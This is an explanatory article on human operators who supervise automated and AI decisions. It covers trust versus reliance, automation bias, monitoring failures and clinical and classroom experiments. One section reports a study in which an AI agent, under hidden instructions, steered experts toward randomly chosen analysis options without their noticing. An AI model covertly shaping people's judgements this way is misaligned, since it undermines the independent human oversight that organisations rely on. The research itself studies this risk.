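# Modelling human operators who work with automated decisions: trust, reliance and variability

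## What does it mean to model a human operator?

An operator model is a mathematical description of a person who supervises, checks or acts on the output of an automated system. It predicts how much the operator will trust the system, which of its outputs they will accept, or where they will make mistakes. Engineers and psychologists build these models for human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person can approve, change or override the machine's decisions. Aircraft cockpits, power-station control rooms and hospital reading rooms all have such systems.

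How well an operator and a machine perform together depends partly on the machine's reliability, which is the probability that it is correct on a given case. It depends just as much on what the operator does with the machine's output, which is harder to determine because it differs between people and changes with experience.

The division of work between operator and machine also matters. In the simplest arrangement, the machine recommends an action and the operator makes the final decision, as when a judge sees a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe this arrangement as common and often preferred by organisations because it keeps a human in control. In aviation and process control, the machine more often acts while the operator supervises. An autopilot holds the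 course, for example, and the pilot steps in only if something looks wrong. In other systems, the machine decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. Engineers call training a machine to make that split "learning to defer". An operator who works under deferral may never see the cases the machine kept, and so cannot catch the mistakes in them.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, largely following Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or leaving the system in control.

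Some earlier authors defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See object that if "trust" means the behaviour, or the intention behind it, then anything else that changes the behaviour will look like a change in trust. They instead use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator who watches a controller perform well comes to believe that it is competent, and this belief contributes to trust. Trust then combines with workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the controller on, and self-confidence (the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system) to produce an intention to use it. Even then, the operator may run out of time to engage the controller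 or may set it up wrongly.

An operator's reliance on automation can differ from their trust in it. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because the job is quicker by hand, or distrust it but use it because too many other tasks are waiting.

In experiments, people's trust in automation only partly predicts how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature on the correlation between the two and found it quite low on average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow AI advice, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation between people in following advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants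 rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. This case is extreme, since ratings in those experiments mostly tracked behaviour. Where the two differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice, so participants had often noticed that an adviser was poor without acting on it.

Modellers cannot observe trust directly, so they treat it as a hidden state and infer it, usually from the operator's reliance on the automation. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) call reliance a behavioural proxy for trust, but add that the strength of the link varies widely. A model that equates the two will overestimate the trust of an operator who relies on the automation because they are busy.

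### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is correct. Much of the literature also uses the older terms "use", "misuse" and "disuse", from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground when its crew failed to intervene after a fault in its automated navigation system. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers.

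Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy checks. It will sound about eleven times in 1,000 checks, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will miss the fault when it occurs. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

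Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong instruction, or to overlook a problem because the system has raised no alert. It is one possible cause of over-reliance. An operator who accepts a wrong output without seeing any contrary evidence has over-relied on the system, but has not necessarily shown automation bias.

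Rates of over-reliance from different studies are often not comparable because the studies count it differently. If a person would have given the same answer as the machine anyway, their agreement is not evidence that the machine influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person first answers alone and then sees advice that differs. ItLabels switching from a correct answer to wrong advice as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice as relying too much on oneself. Other researchers count every wrong output that a person accepts, even if the person was wrong from the start. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten took each approach and two used a third.

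### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds that reliability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Appropriate reliance is accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Calibrated trust does not necessarily lead to appropriate reliance, as a small calculation shows.

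Suppose two operators, Ruth and Omar, work with a system that is right in 90% of cases. Both expect it to be right nine times in ten, so their trust is calibrated. Both accept 90% of its outputs, and both get the right answer in 80% of the cases where they reject its advice. Ruth accepts outputs at random, while Omar accepts exactly the ones that are correct. Ruth and the system together are right in 89% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), while Omar and the system are right in 98% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8).

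| Out of 1,000 cases | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct output | 810 | 900 |
| Accepts wrong output (over-reliance) | 90 | 0 |
| Rejects correct output (under-reliance) | 90 | 0 |
| Rejects wrong output | 10 | 100 |
| Right answers after rejecting | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers in total | 890 | 980 |

Their trust and their reliance rates are identical, so a researcher who recorded only those would find no difference between them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the machine.

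Ruth also does slightly worse than the system would alone. If she cannot tell good output from bad and accepts a share *a* of outputs at random, the pair is right with probability 0.9*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*), which rises with *a*. Her best policy is then to accept everything and score 90%. Yet 90 of her 110 errors are wrong outputs that she accepted. A manager who diagnosed over-reliance from that count and told her to accept less would make her results worse.

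Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published experiments, and they trace it to the definition. Judging each acceptance by whether the output turned out to be right mixes up two abilities: knowing how good the system is in general, and knowing when it is likely to fail. Their alternative compares the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Let *R* be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, *B* the operator's actual score, and *R*ₘ the best score that anyone could reach while accepting the machine's advice as often as the operator does. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

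*R* − *B* = (*R* − *R*ₘ) + (*R*ₘ − *B*)

The part in the first bracket is reliance loss, the loss from accepting advice too often or too rarely overall. The rest is discrimination loss, the loss from accepting advice on the wrong cases. If the information Omar uses is also available to Ruth, her entire nine-point shortfall is discrimination loss.

The split changes how one interprets real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers made people over-rely on it. Participants did accept its advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of their loss in performance, most of which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.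 Advising them to be more sceptical in general would therefore have achieved almost nothing, because they needed help recognising which questions to accept the advice on.

Ruth's trust is correct on average, but it does not change with the case in front of her. Besides calibration, Lee and See had already described two properties of trust that cover part of what she lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment.

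### Why monitoring is hard

Omar is an idealised operator. He knows exactly when a machine more accurate than him has made a mistake, and he gets 80% of those cases right, although the cases a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why real operators struggle to do this. She was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

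Monitoring an automated system is difficult because so little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively attend to a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean.

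When a plant installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator must still judge whether it has decided well. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She argues that nobody can verify such decisions step by step in real time, so the operator can at most ask whether a decision looks acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose view should prevail.

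Automation erodes the skills operators need to take over manual control. An experienced operator can change a process setting with few adjustments and bring the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have lost this skill, and is likely to have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

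Bainbridge's paper is a short argument and reports no experiment, and the half-hour limit is too absolute. Lee and See cite a later study in which operators whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures. Operators detected fewer failures when they had other work to do and the automation was highly reliable, which is the normal condition in a cockpit. The points about skill and about checking a better decision-maker do not depend on the half-hour figure. They also imply that the 80% in the worked example is not a fixed property of a person. Operator drift, meaning change over time in skill, attention or reliance, can lower it. A more reliable machine may speed up this drift by giving the operator less practice and less reason to check its decisions.

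### What an operator model takes in and predicts

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) treats the operator much like any other system component, with inputs, outputs, hidden states and ways of failing. Some operator models need no hidden state. For example, Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing movements, predicts movement time from the distance *D* to a target and the target's width *W*. The predicted time increases linearly with log(*D*/*W*).

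The inputs to a model of reliance might include the system's recommendation, the evidence on the screen, the operator's other tasks, and the system's past successes and failures. From these the model estimates hidden states such as trust, workload or fatigue, and it returns the probability that the operator will accept the next output, intervene or make an error. Wang and Pinto concede that researchers understand many of these states only qualitatively and struggle to define them precisely or measure them, but defend the use of such states because they have proved useful in engineering.

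Psychologists use operator models to explain behaviour, such as whether people ignore an alarm because they distrust it or because they are overloaded. Designers can use them to predict how operators will respond to a new interface before anyone builds it. When a system can defer cases to a person, a model of the operator helps decide which cases to pass on, because deferring makes sense only if the person is likely to do better than the machine. A system can also adapt while it runs, showing more evidence or asking for a second look when its model indicates that the operator is accepting its decisions too readily.

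Safety analysis is the most demanding use of operator models. According to Wang and Pinto, engineers have traditionally left the operator out of safety analysis, except as a safeguard against hazards that arise elsewhere. They argue that it must also include how people fail. Field trials alone cannot supply the evidence. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that an autonomous car would need to drive billions of miles before its safety statistics inspired confidence. Engineers therefore turn to simulation, which tests a model of the machine, its surroundings and its operator in chosen scenarios, or to formal verification, which proves that a property holds under every condition in the model. Such a proof covers the operator's behaviour only as far as the model describes it, and Wang and Pinto consider the operator considerably harder to model than the machine or its surroundings.

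## How well do professionals notice when an automated system is wrong?

Bainbridge argued from general principles that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. To measure how poor, researchers need to know which of a system's outputs are wrong, but in ordinary work nobody keeps a complete list. They therefore run experiments in which they plant errors in the output, show it to professionals, and count how many errors the professionals correct.

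### A system that gets worse during use

An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians notice a system failing while they use it. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to 0%, when every answer was wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

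In the last stage every answer the AI gave was wrong. The physicians rejected at least 58% of these answers, which is far better than accepting them all, but few concluded that the system had failed. Only 12.5% (six people) volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% (eighteen people) said so when the researchers asked directly. Even if those eighteen rejected every answer, the other thirty must have rejected about a third of theirs to bring the average up to 58%, without deciding that the system was broken. This matters because an operator who disagrees with one output keeps using the system, while one who thinks it has failed can switch it off and report it.

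In the first stage, the same physicians relied too little on a good system, before they went on to rely too much on a bad one. The AI was right in 90% of cases and the physicians in about 81%, so in at least nine cases in every hundred the AI was right and the physician was wrong.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right in 52% of cases, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. By contrast, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before judging the case themselves. If judging first reduces deference, it should have helped most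 in the last stage, but it did not. A 13-point difference in one stage of one experiment is too little to show that cognitive forcing does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that it works.

Neely lists several limits: the experiment took place in a laboratory and tested only one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians had not yet finished their training, and the system failed much more suddenly than most real ones do. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage. This may have made the cases harder to judge, as well as giving a further sign that something was wrong, so the fall to 58% can't be attributed to bad advice alone.

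The general finding is old, however. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues found that, compared with reading electrocardiograms unaided, physicians were more accurate with correct computer advice but far less accurate with incorrect advice. More than twenty years later, the upper limit of 42% acceptance in the last stage of the heart-sound experiment falls within the mammogram range.

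### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons with its answer, and fluent reasons might make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 did measure how much wrong advice from a language model lowers physicians' performance.

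*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration entry on MedPath describes these errors as subtle, but of a kind that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

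Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. They considered the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second measure was whether the physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
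| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted gap, which is larger on both measures, comes from a statistical model that tries to remove the effect of other differences between the groups. Adjustment makes sense here because, with only 22 people in each group, chance can easily put more of the strong physicians in one of them. The raw figures are the right ones for comparing this trial with another that reports plain averages.

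Both gaps are averages over six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the raw gap in the cases with wrong advice must have been twice as large, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis. If those cases were also no harder than the others, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in them about six times out of ten. They caught many of the errors or never consulted the advice, but their training did not protect them from the rest.

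Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this trial does not demonstrate automation bias, because wrong information from any source would have had the same effect. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT-4o, so comparing them shows the effect of wrong advice relative to correct advice, but not whether it matters that the advice came from a machine.

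A third group, given the same flawed recommendations but told they came from a human colleague, would settle the question. If that group did as badly as the physicians who thought the errors came from ChatGPT, the objection would be correct. If it did better, the difference would measure how much more the advice influenced physicians when they thought it came from ChatGPT. A fourth group, given no advice, would show whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than on their own.

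Anyone building an operator model needs to know whether people respond differently to a wrong diagnosis from a machine than to one from a colleague. If people weigh all advice in the same way, a general model of advice-taking is enough, and the modeller needs no special term for attitudes to automation.

Some evidence suggests that false information can mislead people even when it doesn't come from a machine. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced those of undergraduates. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where an early number or opinion draws a person's later judgement towards it. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced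 them, while the agents mostly denied it.

### The same error from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in schools that included a control group, which the Pakistani hospital trial lacked. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work each. The work contained five answers, with a list stating which were correct, and was already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

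The mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. In the harsh version the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one. The gap was 3 if the teacher left the 5 unchanged and zero if they corrected it fully.

| Average distance from the deserved mark | Mark said to come from a colleague | Mark said to come from an AI |
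|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. The difference was 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment and 0.20 points (about 14%) in the raw averages. For overly lenient marks, the study found no significant difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible.

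These results largely support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Most of the error was present whichever label the teachers saw. They were already 1.4 points out on average when they believed the overly harsh mark came from a colleague, and the AI label added a few tenths of a point. The experiment cannot show how much of the 1.4 points came from the suggested mark, because no group marked the work without one. Some teachers may have disagreed with the checklist. Several commented that a fair mark should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life.

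The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let an AI grade, rating their willingness at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet they corrected a harsh mark less when it came from an AI than when the identical mark came from a colleague. This is another case in which attitudes to automation failed to predict behaviour.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers leave a harsh AI's mark alone because harshness makes the AI look capable. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the source's ability only after they had marked the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the AI label making the marker seem more competent.

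The task was also much easier than real marking. The checklist showed teachers the evidence that the mark was wrong, and correcting it took only simple arithmetic. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to separate reluctance to overrule the source from inability to see the error. Many of these teachers did not fully correct the error, even though they had all the information they needed to see it.

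### Rejecting advice that is right

The review article *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* says that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that agree with what they already believed.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an often-cited trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases either with conventional resources only or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so having access to the model gave physicians almost none of its advantage.

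This is only indirect evidence of under-reliance. The physicians were given a chatbot rather than a finished recommendation, so some may have missed the right answer because they never asked the right question, not because they saw the answer and rejected it.

The result fitted the evidence at the time on people working with AI. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Adding AI improved results when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people to a more accurate AI made results worse. This is because, as Ruth's case in the worked example shows, a person who checks a more accurate machine improves the result only if they can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

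Most of the experiments in that meta-analysis predate language-model assistants, and later results are mixed. Medical Economics reports on a *JAMA* essay that reaches the same conclusion for medicine, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had such training and scored very well with error-free advice, but the training did not stop them from following incorrect advice.

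### Influence where neither option is wrong

All of these experiments had a right answer, but much professional work has none. An analyst, for example, may have to choose between two sensible ways of measuring the same thing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how an AI agent affects such decisions. The experiment came from Anthropic, which makes the agent.

They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action has had. Each spent about an hour with the agent, Claude Code, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. On the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

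- measuring productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms' productivity levels after statistical adjustment, or comparing how much each group of farms changed over time
- assessing the effect on all members or only on the farms that had enrolled
- counting every farm equally or weighting farms by how much they produce

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flip, and none guessed.

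Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would have been 50%, because the coin flip was unrelated to the merits of the options. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect as the difference between two groups. If about 86% of participants choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's preference has shifted the choice by 72 percentage points.

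The German news site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that professionals who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 77% of the decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the professional had taken any position, and in 39% the professional neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

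Both options were defensible, so none of this is over-reliance, and the 86% doesn't measure how many errors these analysts would have missed. Taking the agent's suggestion may even have been reasonable, since a busy analyst who sees two acceptable methods loses no accuracy by using the one the agent suggested. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right answers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of analyses had serious flaws in method or code without AI, compared with 6% with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

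The agent's influence matters because an organisation that asks an expert to sign off a recommendation expects an independent judgement. After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Similarly, the estate agents denied that the listed price had affected them. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had persuaded participants or they had just gone along with it. In either case, asking the experts afterwards would not have revealed how much the agent had influenced them.

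The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation, which the cooperative would have acted on. The agent's preference moved it by 17 percentage points, a gap that could be chance (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, an agent could largely determine a recommendation through the earlier choices, without saying anything about the recommendation itself.

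The experiment used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Their agent was also instructed to take sides. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, an agent without such instructions still favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. If a hundred analysts follow the same default instead of each flipping a coin, they will agree with one another rather than reach a range of conclusions, and a reader may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

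### From planted errors to rare failures

Researchers plant far more errors than a system in use would normally make. In the Pakistani trial, one group received wrong advice in half of its cases, and every mark the Greek teachers saw was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as giving the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

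Studies include so many planted errors because a low error rate would produce too few to measure how often people notice them. If a system were wrong once in 1,000 cases and 48 physicians read 50 cases each, they would see only about two or three errors in total.

But the error rate also changes what a sensible operator should do. Suppose an operator notices something that is twenty times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of an error by twenty, so how strongly the operator should suspect an error depends on how often the system is wrong in general.

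| How often the system is wrong | Probability that this output is wrong, given the warning sign |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A sign that should convince an operator in a laboratory that the system is wrong would barely raise suspicion of a very reliable system. Operators therefore miss some rare errors because they correctly believe the system is nearly always right and act accordingly, not because they are biased or careless. Even a 2% chance of error may justify a second look when checking takes little effort and the mistake would be serious.

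Participants in these experiments usually don't know how many errors to expect. If they did, detection rates would greatly overstate how well people notice rare failures. A physician who thinks that ChatGPT is right 95% of the time will still believe this when the first planted error appears, much as they would in a clinic. Each person's response to their first error is therefore better evidence about rare failures than the session average, especially if the error follows a long run of correct output. Dratsch and colleagues used a short run of this kind, with ten correct suggestions. Responses to later errors show how quickly people revise their opinion of the system, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that this can be slow. A 2026 paper by Vinas, Blanco and Matute is titled *Doctors vs. Algorithms: Physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions*.

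Other differences between the laboratory and the workplace could make professionals better or worse at noticing errors at work. Participants know that someone is studying them, and usually have one task and no interruptions. Neely doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. In the study that Lee and See cite, operators missed more failures once they had other work to do, which supports this view. But a physician at work can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague. Most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot*, and these offer few such opportunities to correct an early mistake.

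Trials in real clinics avoid an artificial setting, but they lack a list of the system's errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it does not show how those physicians would have handled a wrong assessment, because the analysis compared the style and content of notes and did not count mistakes.

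As a compromise, Neely proposes slipping known errors into live work and recording how many the reviewers catch. With one planted error in every 200 cases, an organisation would still need 20,000 cases to observe 100 responses. If the system's own error rate was one in 1,000, the reviewers would also see six times as many errors as before, which would give them more reason to check.

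## What do operators do with automated advice outside the laboratory?

Researchers who study operators at work record how often the operators use a system, how many of its actions they approve, and what happens afterwards. These records cover months of ordinary work, so they can show reliance falling or growing as habits form. But researchers seldom know which of the system's outputs are wrong, so they usually cannot tell whether an operator was right to rely on it more or less.

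### Doctors who stopped using an AI stethoscope

Many people who receive an automated aid do not keep using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in British general practice of a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give a yes or no for a weakly pumping heart (a sign of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and heart valve disease.

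The researchers randomly assigned 205 practices to two groups. Staff at 96 practices, with about 702,000 registered patients, received the stethoscopes and training in their use. The other 109 practices, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as before. The trial's protocol, published under the same title, let clinicians decide when to use the device.

Over twelve months, the practices given the AI stethoscope diagnosed new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so supplying the device did not increase diagnoses. This comparison includes every registered patient, whether or not anyone examined them with the device, which makes it the relevant one for a health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscopes.

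Staff made 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, fewer than two for every hundred registered patients. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34% of all the recordings. On those figures, the other 91 practices averaged about 92 recordings each over the year, fewer than two a week.

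The reasons clinicians gave were mostly practical. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Kelshiker as saying that the device added steps to routine care and did not fit well with electronic health records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean recording. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a link to the records above financial incentives.

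Doubts about accuracy may also have contributed. Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. Parasuraman and Riley's explanation of disuse suggests that some doctors would give up on a device with so many false alarms, though clinicians stressed a different reason.

People can have a good opinion of a system and still use it little. *Asthma clinical decision support systems in primary care*, a review, gives figures from three small trials of software that advises on asthma treatment. Clinicians used the software in 8%, 20% and 34% of the cases where they could have. Users in the second and third trials gave positive feedback, but use fell rapidly during the third.

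An aid can do better when operators don't have to choose to use it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a randomised trial with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, in which an algorithm checked electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Teams with the algorithm diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, and the other teams in 1.6%. Pillay, who contrasts the two trials, points out that the algorithm's result appeared in the electrocardiogram report itself, along with an automatic alert recommending a scan. The trials took place in different countries and health systems, so their designs may not explain all of the difference in results.

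In TRICORDER, the doctors' main decision was whether to ask for a recommendation at all, so an operator model that starts when a recommendation appears would leave out most of what happened.

### The patients whom doctors did examine

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope with similar patients from the control practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) quotes the results:

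| New diagnoses of | Rate relative to similar control patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Heart valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

In August 2025, months before the main result came out, the BBC and the *Guardian* reported the trial as a success based on this comparison. In his StatsChat article, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why the comparison is much weaker evidence. The researchers randomly assigned the device to practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. A doctor who suspects heart failure is more likely to use the device and to order the blood test that confirms the disease, so the suspicion may lead to the diagnosis with little help from the AI. The researchers tried to match patients on measurable characteristics, but they could link records for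 only about half of those examined. Control patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, which might not have involved a stethoscope.

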